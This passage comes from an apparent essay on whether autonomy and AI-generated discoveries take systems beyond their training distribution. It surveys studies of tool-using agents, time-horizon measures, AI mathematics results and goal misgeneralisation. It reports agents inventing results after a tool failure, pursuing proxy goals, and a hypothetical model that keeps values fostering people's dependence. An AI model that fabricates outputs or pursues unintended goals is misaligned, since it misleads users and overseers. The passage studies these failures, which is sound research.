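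These effects can occur without autonomy, since a bank's model can change its borrowers' behaviour even if a loan officer signs every contract. But autonomy probably makes them stronger. If a buyer rejects half of the brokers that the purchasing agent proposes, brokers have less reason to adapt to the agent, so ε is smaller.

### Tool-using agents under four kinds of shift

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) divide the shifts that tool-using agents face into four kinds: changes in users' queries, in the actions tools make available, in the observations tools return, and in the whole task domain. They built a simulated map service with 12 tools. Its tasks, such as finding the place a phone number belongs to or working out a ticket price, took one to six steps. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, on 6,050 tasks and tested them on 880 others.

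One version learned by imitating worked examples, and the other by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries the task itself and receives rewards for success. On test tasks without a shift, the first got about 82 per cent right and the second about 91 per cent. The table shows the percentage of that accuracy each version kept after a change.

| Kind of shift | Change | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
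|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Request buried in irrelevant text | 91 | 67 |
| Action | New rule for calculating adult ticket prices | 84 | 101 |
| Action | Tools must run in the reverse order | 48 | 48 |
| Observation | Price tool fails and names a replacement | 59 | 97 |
| Observation | Price tool returns nothing, though another tool would work | 56 | 55 |
| Domain | Medical registration in place of maps | 72 | 96 |

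The agent trained with reinforcement learning did much better than the one trained by imitation in the new domain and when clearly instructed to use another tool. It did worse when the request contained a lot of irrelevant text, and no better when the order of the tools changed. Both agents could read the new order in the tools' documentation, but they often kept following the old one.

When a necessary tool failed and no alternative existed, the imitator almost always made up an answer. The reinforcement learner often detected the failure but still made up an answer. In one run, its output stated that the distance tool was unavailable and gave 10,000 metres as the result. Lv and colleagues attribute this to rewards based on the assumption that every problem had a solution.

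Replacing the simulated distance tool with a real driving-distance service produced the same patterns. But the study tested only one small model on short tasks. The researchers argue that early errors spread through later steps, but they did not vary how long the agents worked without supervision. The results therefore provide evidence about how an agent's environment affects it, but little evidence about the effect of working unsupervised for longer.

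### Whether training can widen as fast as use

Reinforcement learning gives a serious reason to doubt the autonomy half of premise 1. The 2010 result concerns a system trained only on situations an expert encountered. A system that learns by trial and error also trains on situations its own actions produce, including the aftermath of its mistakes. In that respect it resembles DAgger, but it learns from rewards instead of an expert's answers. If developers train agents on ever longer tasks, the training distribution may widen as fast as the range of situations the agents meet in use, so greater autonomy need not take them further from their training.

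The best-known evidence on long tasks comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers more than a hundred software tasks. It measures a task's length by how long a human expert would take, not by how long the agent runs. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time.

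Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 50 per cent horizon grew from 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. This growth supports the objection. If the error rate per step had stayed the same while tasks became a hundred times longer, the models would have completed hardly any of the long tasks. Better training must have reduced the errors or taught the models to recover from them.

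A 50 per cent success rate is too low for most unsupervised work, so METR also reports an 80 per cent horizon. Suppose an agent has a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours and the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of a task. It would then succeed on 80 per cent of tasks that take about 3.9 hours and 99 per cent of tasks that take about 10 minutes. Real failures need not follow this pattern, but METR's 80 per cent horizons are also much shorter than its 50 per cent ones. The 50 per cent horizon is therefore a poor planning guide for a company that can tolerate only one failure in a hundred.

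The largest values are also very uncertain. To estimate a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model completes and some that it fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. The confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks. In March, METR (2026) reported that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis, and that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent.

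In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented newer METR evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer tasks and showed that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a news report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That figure is third-hand, so it deserves less weight than METR's own.

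In the same update, the models did worse on tasks that depend on judgement. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. The objection is weaker for such work because developers have no quick way to reward good decisions.

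METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes compounding errors dangerous. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its original tasks differ from real work. The tasks allow automatic scoring, they involve no other agents, and very few punish single mistakes. In the DAgger result's terms, *u* is small on such tasks. An agent could have a time horizon of many hours on them and still be a poor choice for sending irreversible payments to brokers who are adapting to its habits.

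Data from real work suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports that the 80 per cent horizon on research tasks inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. He argues that mechanically scored tests favour clear-cut tasks over the messier ones common in everyday work. Real tasks may simply be harder or have less clear goals, so the slower growth is not necessarily due to unfamiliarity.

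Time horizons also can't show whether the training distribution has expanded to cover longer tasks. As with any benchmark, a model that completes a week-long task may have trained on many similar ones.

Lv and colleagues ran a small but direct test of widening the training distribution, replacing some of the imitator's worked examples with disrupted ones, including tasks that had no solution. When a necessary tool had failed for good, the imitator's rate of correct refusals rose from 0.2 to 99.6 per cent. Adding only the unsolvable tasks raised it to 99.2 per cent, while adding only examples of recovery from misleading or outdated tool results raised it to just 1.7 per cent. Training on one kind of trouble therefore did little to prepare the imitator for another. Developers who want training to keep pace with autonomy have to anticipate the kinds of trouble an agent will meet, or build simulations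 varied enough to produce them.

### Duration, access and correction

There is stronger evidence that a lack of correction takes a system further from its training than that long runs or broad access do. In the DAgger result, the same 100 steps at the same error rate can produce a loss of 0.1 or 10, depending on whether a single wrong action can be corrected. Longer runs increase the loss in both cases, but they are disastrous only when mistakes persist. The calculator agent shows that a long run need not take a system any further from its training.

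A failed software test or a clear error message can bring an agent back to a familiar situation, just as a person's correction can. In the map experiment, the reinforcement learner kept 97 per cent of its accuracy when the broken price tool returned the name of a replacement, but only 55 per cent when the tool returned nothing. The imitator did badly in both cases, so a correction helps only if training has taught the agent to use it.

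Broader access also exposes an agent to more kinds of change. An agent that can only read quotes never has to deal with a failed payment, but one with access to email, accounts and suppliers' websites can encounter changes in any of them and cause some of those changes itself. The evidence for this is less direct, because Lv and colleagues changed the tools but did not compare agents with narrow and wide access. Wide access can also help, since an agent with a second tool can use it to check or replace the first.

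The part of premise 1 about autonomy is therefore true only under some conditions. More autonomy is likely to take an agent further from its training when the agent has wide access, its mistakes are hard to reverse, and its training included few situations like those its mistakes create. It does not necessarily do so when the task is narrow or the agent has practised recovering from its own errors.

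None of these studies varied only the amount of supervision and measured how far the system moved from its training. The furniture maker could do so by giving the same agent the same simulated orders three times, with a buyer approving every step, one step in ten, or none. It could then train a classifier, like the one Ben-David and colleagues used, to distinguish the agent's situations at steps 1, 10 and 100 from its training records. If autonomy itself takes the agent further from its training, the classifier should become more accurate as the unsupervised runs go on, and the gap in accuracy between those runs and the supervised ones should widen.

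## Does producing new ideas take a system further from its training?

An agent that makes no mistakes can still reach situations unlike those in its training by discovering something new. The philosopher Margaret Boden, who wrote about creativity and computers, distinguished three kinds of creativity, which differ in how far they take a system from familiar situations.

Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. The furniture maker's agent might pool its varnish order with a local boatbuilder's to get a bulk discount. Exploratory creativity searches within a space whose rules stay fixed, as when the agent tries thousands of delivery schedules for the same wholesalers. Transformational creativity changes the space. The agent might propose that the company stop buying timber and take a share in a sawmill, and it would then face decisions about saw blades and tree diseases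 that its records don't cover.

New combinations are nearly always absent from the training data. Ten thousand known methods make about 50 million pairs, and nobody has written about most of them. But the parts are familiar, so a model may handle the pair well. Exploration also leads to new cases, but a developer can let the system search the same space during training. A chess program reaches positions that nobody has played, but the board and rules are the same as in training. Transformation is the most likely to take a system out of distribution, because a developer can't easily prepare it for situations that nobody has thought of.

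Even a transforming idea has no effect until someone uses it. The sawmill proposal changes nothing for the agent until the company buys the share or the agent bases further plans on the expected purchase.

### Generation, selection and accumulation

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that a system that keeps discovering things produces its own distribution shift. He divides progress into generation, which produces many candidate ideas, selection, which keeps the ones that work, and open-ended accumulation, which builds further ideas on those. Evolution and science both have all three. Each discovery gives the system options that didn't exist during its training, so it has to make choices that training never covered. Later discoveries build on earlier ones, so the gap between the system's training and the choices it faces can keep growing for as long as it runs.

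Selection can rely on outside evidence, such as an experiment. It can also rely on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else one knows. He imagines mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although they received no new data.

Byrnes illustrates the resulting shift with a thought experiment. Ev, a designer with great but limited powers, creates human beings 100,000 years ago and wants them to be good at passing on their genes. She gives them an aversion to pain, a taste for sugar and a liking for views from high places, which show where food and danger lie. She tests the design in Africa, finds that it works, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, people are eating ice cream, using birth control, taking drugs to suppress the hunger she designed, and sitting indoors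 exploring imaginary landscapes in video games.

People today have roughly the same brains as the people Ev tested, so the change came from what they had discovered and passed on. The story shows how a design can pass a thorough test and still behave in ways its designer never expected, once its users or descendants have accumulated enough discoveries.

The story doesn't show how likely this is for AI, since Ev is fictional and it draws on only one species. Ev also stayed away for 100,000 years, while a developer can watch a system and retrain it. Byrnes accepts that supervision makes a big difference, but he expects people will eventually build systems that run the whole process alone. A surprising outcome is also not always a failure, and Ev might be fairly pleased that people still have children and humanity has not died out. The next section takes up the separate question of whether a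 system's goals persist through such a shift.

### Pope's reply on evolution

Quintin Pope, another AI safety researcher, had earlier criticised arguments that predict a sudden leap in AI abilities by comparing AI training with human evolution. In his view, humans leapt ahead for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly all of that learning disappears when it dies, and only small genetic changes carry over. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. If culture preserves even one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, it advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. Culture therefore let humans build on a huge amount of learning that would otherwise have been lost. AI developers already put most of their computing power into training large models, so Pope sees no similar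 pool of wasted learning for AI to use.

He also denies that modern people are an example of a system trained in one environment and used in another, because each person learns in the environment they are born into. On this view, ancient and modern people are two training runs of the same design on different data, which is not distribution shift in the sense used here. He expects an AI system to need new data from a field before it can get much better in that field.

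Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor comparison, and he invented Ev to replace it. Ev stands for the programmers, a human lifetime of learning stands for AI training, and adults stand for trained systems that never quite stop learning. He replies that Pope explains how people pass on ideas but neglects how they select ideas and build on them. He also denies that the leap happened only once. He thinks that if Ev went away for another 100,000 years, she would be even more surprised when she returned. As for new data, he points out that some scientists learn far more than others from the same measurements, and that good theories help people choose which measurements to make.

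Pope's argument is a good reason not to infer a sudden leap in AI abilities from human history. It is a weaker objection to the claim that discoveries cause distribution shift, because a discovery adds new options whether it arrives quickly or slowly. His point about separate training runs is more relevant to that claim. A system that keeps training on the situations its discoveries create widens its training distribution to include them, much as reinforcement learning can cover the situations that follow an agent's own errors. But if discoveries accumulate in the system's notes while its parameters stay the same, the situations it faces become less and less like those it was trained on.

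### Why verifiers matter

A verifier is a reliable external test of whether an output is right. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became far better than any human at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It could learn this way because the rules of chess determine who has won. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean is a verifier. Mathematicians write a proof as computer code, and Lean accepts it only if every step follows. Programmers can also test code by running it, although the tests may miss some faults.

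The verifier's quality matters so much because good new ideas are rare. Suppose an agent generates 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are good. A reviewer who accepts 90 per cent of good ideas and 10 per cent of bad ones will accept 9 good ideas and 99 bad ones, so only about 8 per cent of the accepted ideas are good. A proof checker that never accepts a bad idea would raise that share to 100 per cent, even if it missed some of the good ones.

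The difference grows when results build on one another. If a result depends on 20 earlier ones, and each is right 99 per cent of the time, the chance that all 20 are right is about 82 per cent, assuming the errors are independent. If each is right 90 per cent of the time, the chance falls to about 12 per cent.

Business, law and strategy have no checker of this kind, and their results arrive slowly and depend partly on luck. Suppose the furniture maker wants to know whether a new buying policy has cut failures from 5 per cent of orders to 4 per cent. By the usual statistical standards, it needs about 6,700 orders under each policy. At 10,000 orders a year, the comparison takes about 16 months, and by then the brokers may have changed their habits. A court may take years to decide whether a new kind of contract is valid, and a general can't rerun a war to compare strategies.

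Pope describes the requirement as a gap between generating and discriminating, meaning that a system can teach itself only if it is better at judging its outputs than at producing them. Byrnes thinks this underestimates human discernment, which can improve without outside answers. For example, people developed most of mathematics before proof checkers existed. An AI system with equally good discernment could make progress in law or business too, so the lack of a verifier limits present methods but may not limit future ones.

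### What AI systems have discovered in mathematics

Anyone who claims that a system has discovered a result must first rule out that it found the result in existing work. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website listing the problems, had marked them as open only because he didn't know of a solution.

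Bloom later helped to build a stricter test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), which gave five AI models 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 of computing and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean without human help. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, and the other four models resolved none. In further attempts, often with larger budgets, Astra resolved five in total, at a cost of more than $220,000. The proof checker kept the failed attempts from adding any false theorems.

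One of the five concerns sets of *n* whole numbers in which every possible selection has a different sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. Mathematicians had found sets in which that fraction was about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be made as small as one likes if *n* is large enough.

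This result counts as innovation because it was new and correct, but it is harder to say which of Boden's three kinds it was. The proof uses linear algebra, a standard tool, to build a sequence of matrices with special properties, so it looks more like combination or exploration than a change to the space. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that novelty is difficult to measure, because solutions to open problems often arrange known ideas in a new way and experts need time to recognise a truly new one. In a more striking case, Quanta Magazine reports that another AI solution used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems, which is accumulation whether people or machines did the later work.

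OpenAI's own results are more numerous, but outsiders have checked them less thoroughly. In October 2026, the company released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results, and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results the company considered significant.

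About 42 per cent of the main results in OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in less than a day. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* explains that a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. This shows, on a small scale, how an error spreads when new results build on earlier ones. Three in 722 is not an error rate, because it includes only what people found on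 the first day.

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a mathematician still has to check that the statement means the same as the original problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. A Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen then found that the Lean proof did not match the written paper. Hansen still believes that the Lean code contains a correct solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

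The mismatch may be more serious in another case. OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post, argues that the proof establishes a weaker kind of existence than the prize problem requires. If so, the proof that Lean verified is correct but does not solve the prize problem.

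These successes show that AI systems can find solutions that aren't in their training data when a verifier rejects their failed attempts. We can't tell from them how far the systems have moved from their training, because nobody has measured how familiar the steps of the proofs were.

### Unfamiliar games and untested research ideas

The ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3 to test how well systems cope with unfamiliar situations. It consists of simple games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. People can solve all of the games, but the best AI model scored below 1 per cent when the foundation released the test in March 2026. In September the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The model scored 99.9 per cent with another harness, which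 used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory.

Both scores date from the same day, so the difference between them suggests that a model's ability to build on its earlier findings depends heavily on the software around it. The rise since March is evidence that AI systems are not helpless in unfamiliar settings, although developers may have trained newer models on similar games. The games also respond to every move, so a player can quickly test a guess about the rules.

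Research ideas get much slower feedback. Experts in one study rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than ideas from human researchers. In a later study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out one randomly assigned idea for research on language models without being told its source. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. Each idea took an average of 103 hours to carry out, and 58 expert reviewers then scored the finished projects. The table gives average scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

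| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores, but with only 43 ideas this final difference could be due to chance. The model dates from 2024, so current models might do better.

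One would expect this drop if more original ideas are less reliable, but Si and colleagues did not measure how far each idea was from the training data. The agent may simply have been good at writing attractive proposals. The study is better evidence about how well experts select ideas. Those who read only the proposals preferred the AI ideas, and it took about 4,400 hours of work to find out that this preference was mistaken or at least exaggerated.

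Si and colleagues suggest feeding experimental results back into the next round of ideas, and *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists this as an open problem. AI reviewers would be quicker than experiments but probably less reliable. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI-written reviews give too much weight to technical validity and too little to novelty.

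### Whether released models still lack the full loop

Byrnes claimed that no publicly available model combined generation, selection and open-ended accumulation to any significant degree. He thought accumulation was the main gap. A person who realises a belief is wrong can drop it for good, whereas a model's conclusions stay only in its working memory until developers retrain it.

In formal mathematics, released models can now generate and select ideas, because they can propose proofs and test them in Lean. They can also accumulate results to some extent within a single task. Adamczewski and Bloom gave their agent a memory that lasted throughout an attempt, so it could build on partial results for many hours. But solving a problem did not change the model's parameters. Astra disproved one conjecture in all six of its attempts, using three distinct arguments, but these attempts did not make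 it more capable.

When developers train a new model on what earlier models discovered, it starts from those discoveries, and they are no longer outside its training. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, many of them in OpenAI's October release. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns that published solutions may end up in the training data of later models.

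Open-ended discovery also includes choosing what to work on. The Erdős test doesn't measure this, because Bloom chose the problems. OpenAI's unreleased model may choose some of its own problems. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspected the model had posed some of the questions in the manuscripts itself, because those questions were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI did not respond to a question about this.

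Byrnes's claim therefore still seems right about the open-ended accumulation of ideas in released models, especially outside mathematics and code. It is now too strong for formal mathematics, where a single run can generate results, select among them and build on them for hours or days. The distribution shift he predicted from a model's own ideas could begin within such a run, but it will probably be limited as long as the run ends and the next one starts with the same parameters.

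### When a discovery changes the world for others

An innovation can also cause distribution shift for systems that did not help produce it. People fit models, rules and institutions to the world as it is, and a discovery can change that world.

For example, Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $100,000 on computing to find cryptographic weaknesses with its model Claude Mythos Preview. Suppose a bank's fraud detector treats a valid digital signature as strong evidence that a payment is genuine, and an AI system then discovers how to forge such signatures. Forged payments may look exactly like genuine ones. If criminals also copy the usual pattern of payments, the bank faces a concept shift, because the detector's inputs barely change but a signed payment is less likely to be genuine.

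The effects of a theorem may take longer to appear. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely accepted assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. Hindustan Times reports that the assumption has implications for fields from computational biology to database management. If the disproof holds up, researchers in those fields may have to reconsider which problems take too long to solve. But a proof that a faster method is possible doesn't necessarily provide a practical one.

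Laws can go out of date in the same way. The American ban on onion futures covers a particular kind of contract. If a purchasing agent invented a different contract with the same economic effect, the unchanged law would no longer achieve its purpose. Scientific institutions face a related problem. Mathematicians built their peer review system for papers that people write one at a time, and OpenAI released 722 papers at once.

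Human inventors have always changed the world for others, so this route to distribution shift is not unique to AI. It would matter more if AI systems produced discoveries faster than people could update their models and rules. The system that makes a discovery can stay within its own training distribution. For example, it could find a flaw in a signature scheme using methods it had practised thousands of times, and a bank's fraud detector would then be operating in unfamiliar conditions.

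## What fails far from training: skill or goals

According to Premise 2, an AI system far from its training may lose its skill or pursue the wrong goal. Researchers call the second failure goal misgeneralisation. The system acts competently in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one its developers intended. This can do more damage than a loss of skill. A purchasing agent that can't read contracts soon gets stuck, but one that reads them well and has the wrong goal can place hundreds of bad orders that look sound.

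### The CoinRun experiment

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations. One used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and avoids enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. A computer generates the levels, so the agent can't rely on a memorised route, but during training the researchers always put the coin at the right-hand end.

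The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout, but in training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same points, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so its success rate means little without a comparison. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.1 per cent of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

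When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to pursue it. They had already learned robust skills from the original levels, which varied greatly in layout and obstacles. But they couldn't learn the goal from those levels, because the coin's position never varied.

Langosco and colleagues think goal misgeneralisation needs at least two conditions. Training must be varied enough to produce skills that still work when circumstances change, and there must be a proxy, a simpler goal that matches the intended one in training but not elsewhere. Both conditions are common, because most useful training is varied and most complicated tasks contain proxies, such as low quotes in the furniture maker's records.

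### Telling a wrong goal from a breakdown

It isn't obvious when a program has a goal. Langosco and colleagues ask whether a system's behaviour in the new setting is better explained as maximising some reward or as following a fixed routine that isn't aimed at anything. If the first explanation fits better and the system still earns little of the intended reward, they count this as goal misgeneralisation.

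In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues add that the system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They provisionally count it as capable if a little extra training, or a different prompt, would quickly get it to do the task well. Neither definition requires the system to want anything or to explicitly represent a goal.

One of their examples shows both kinds of failure in the same agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they instead replaced the expert with a guide that always took a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the guide past every obstacle, although it could observe its score falling. It scored far below zero, whereas an agent that did nothing would usually have scored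 0 or 1.

Shah and colleagues also found goal misgeneralisation after self-generated shift. In one game, an agent collected apples while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields to destroy the monsters. The researchers trained it on runs of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present and shields were valuable. When they let it run for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and kept collecting shields, which were now useless, at the expense of apples. The longer run therefore took the agent beyond its training, as premise 1 predicts. An agent trained on runs of 100 steps did not have this problem.

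In another game, an agent earned rewards by chopping down trees and kept learning as it played. The trees grew back more slowly as fewer remained. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster was always better. Once it became skilful, it usually cleared the whole forest and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, a cleared forest never grew back, so the agent could not recover from its mistake.

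A goal is a less convincing explanation in some other cases. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a language model, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as *j* + *o* − 6, each with exactly two unknowns. When given 6 + 2, the model asked "What's 6?" The researchers describe its goal as asking at least one question before answering. One could equally call this a habit, and calling it a goal would add little to predictions of the model's behavior.

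### When the revealing cases are rare

The 2 per cent result from CoinRun raises the question of how often training must include cases where the proxy and the intended goal diverge. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) answers it with a definition and two theorems.

They call a situation distinguishing if an agent can score perfectly on the proxy and still fall more than *C* short of the best possible score on the true goal. In a non-distinguishing situation, any agent that scores perfectly on the proxy also scores perfectly on the true goal. In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, the share of distinguishing situations rises from α in training to β in use, and all other situations are non-distinguishing.

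Suppose each of the purchasing agent's orders gets a score between 0 and 1. Brokers account for 1 per cent of the training orders, so α is 0.01, and training stops once the agent's average score is within ε = 0.02 of the best possible. An agent that always takes the cheapest quote loses at most 1 point on 1 per cent of orders, or 0.01 on average, so it meets this standard. If brokers later account for half of all orders and *C* is 0.6, the same agent can lose more than 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, on average.

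The first theorem shows that ordinary training can accept an agent of this kind whenever α is no larger than ε. It doesn't establish how likely training is to produce one, because it includes no assumption about which acceptable agents training tends to produce.

The second theorem concerns a different training method, based on regret, which is the gap between the agent's score in a situation and the best score anyone could have achieved there. In minimax regret training, an adversary keeps choosing the situations where the agent's regret is largest, and the agent learns to make that maximum regret as small as possible. An agent that always takes the cheapest quote has high regret on broker orders, so the adversary gives it more of them until it learns to check whether brokers deliver. If training gets within ε of the ideal, the agent's average score is within ε of the best possible for any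 mix of situations the adversary could have chosen. In the example, the loss is at most 0.02 instead of more than 0.3.

An adversary that instead looked for the lowest scores could pick orders that no supplier could fill. Every agent would fail those orders, so the agent would learn nothing about brokers from them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three maze games. With ordinary training, agents pursued the proxy until distinguishing levels made up about 10 per cent of training in two of the games and about 1 per cent in the third. Regret-based methods usually worked with smaller shares. The best version, which edited levels and was given the highest possible score for each one, worked at every nonzero share they tested, down to one level in 100,000.

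A program can calculate the highest possible score in a small maze, but nobody can do this for most real work. When the same method had to estimate that score in the most complicated game, it did worse than ordinary training. The theorem also assumes that developers can simulate the distinguishing situations and reward the right behaviour in them. For the furniture maker, developers would have to simulate brokers and know which ones deliver.

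### Predicting which goal an agent carries over

Developers could prepare for goal misgeneralisation more easily if they could predict which goal an agent would pursue in a new setting. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict an agent's goal from its training history. They trained 298 agents to find objects in mazes, such as a red cross or a black diamond. Some agents had one stage of training, and others had two, with a different object to find in each stage. They then tested the agents on 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object each agent reached first in 100 mazes per pair. The test objects included one colour and two shapes that no agent had been trained to find.

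The agents' preferences were mostly consistent, even though training had not taught them how to choose. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent, and in about 90 per cent of the held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second.

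Brown and Young explain these preferences with a model in which each feature, such as redness or cross shape, has a number. An object's value is roughly the sum of its features' numbers, and training on an object changes those numbers until its value reaches a target. In a simplified version where all features are equally easy to learn, suppose the numbers start at zero and the target is 4. Training on a red diamond gives 2 to red and 2 to diamond. The agent then trains on a red cross, which is already worth 2 because it is red. Training splits the missing 2 points equally between red and cross, so red rises to 3 and cross to 1, while diamond stays at 2.

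If this agent has to choose between a black diamond and a black cross, and black is worth nothing, then in the model it chooses the diamond with probability 1/(1 + e^−(2−1)), or about 73 per cent, even though its latest training rewarded only the cross. Without the first stage, the cross's value would have risen to 2 instead of 1, so the earlier training also weakened the later goal.

The full model has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all 298 agents. Each agent has 4.8 million parameters. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents trained in one stage, it also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order seems to explain only a small part of the differences.

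These results suggest that goals can carry over predictably, at least for agents in simple mazes. All the agents used the same kind of network and training method, and the researchers trained each agent only once. Commercial language models go through more stages of training, and their goals may not break down into separate features like colour and shape. Before using a method like this, a developer would also need to know which features of a new situation the model responds to.

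### Do capabilities generalise further than alignment?

An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers intended. The AI safety researchers Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that capabilities generalise further than alignment. They expect a system that becomes very capable far outside its training to keep its skills but lose its intended goals. Quintin Pope argues the reverse, as does Beren Millidge in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024).

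Soares and Yudkowsky start from the claim that the world corrects false beliefs. If a model's predictions are wrong, its plans fail, and either training or the model's own reasoning can fix the error. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, gives the example of a model that has wrongly learned that answers to logarithm problems nearly always begin with 2. When the model uses such an answer to design a bridge, the calculation doesn't fit the rest of the design, and the model can trace the mistake. Few people dispute this part of the argument, although the correction works much better in fields with a good verifier.

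They also claim that nothing in the world corrects wrong values in the same way. In the Goodfire essay, a model that should have learned to be kind has also learned to make people psychologically dependent on it. If the model notices this tendency, it will use the values it already has to decide whether to keep it. Its bridges will stand up whether or not it does. Soares argues that many kinds of training push a system towards the same general skills, but nothing comparable pushes it towards the goals that people prefer.

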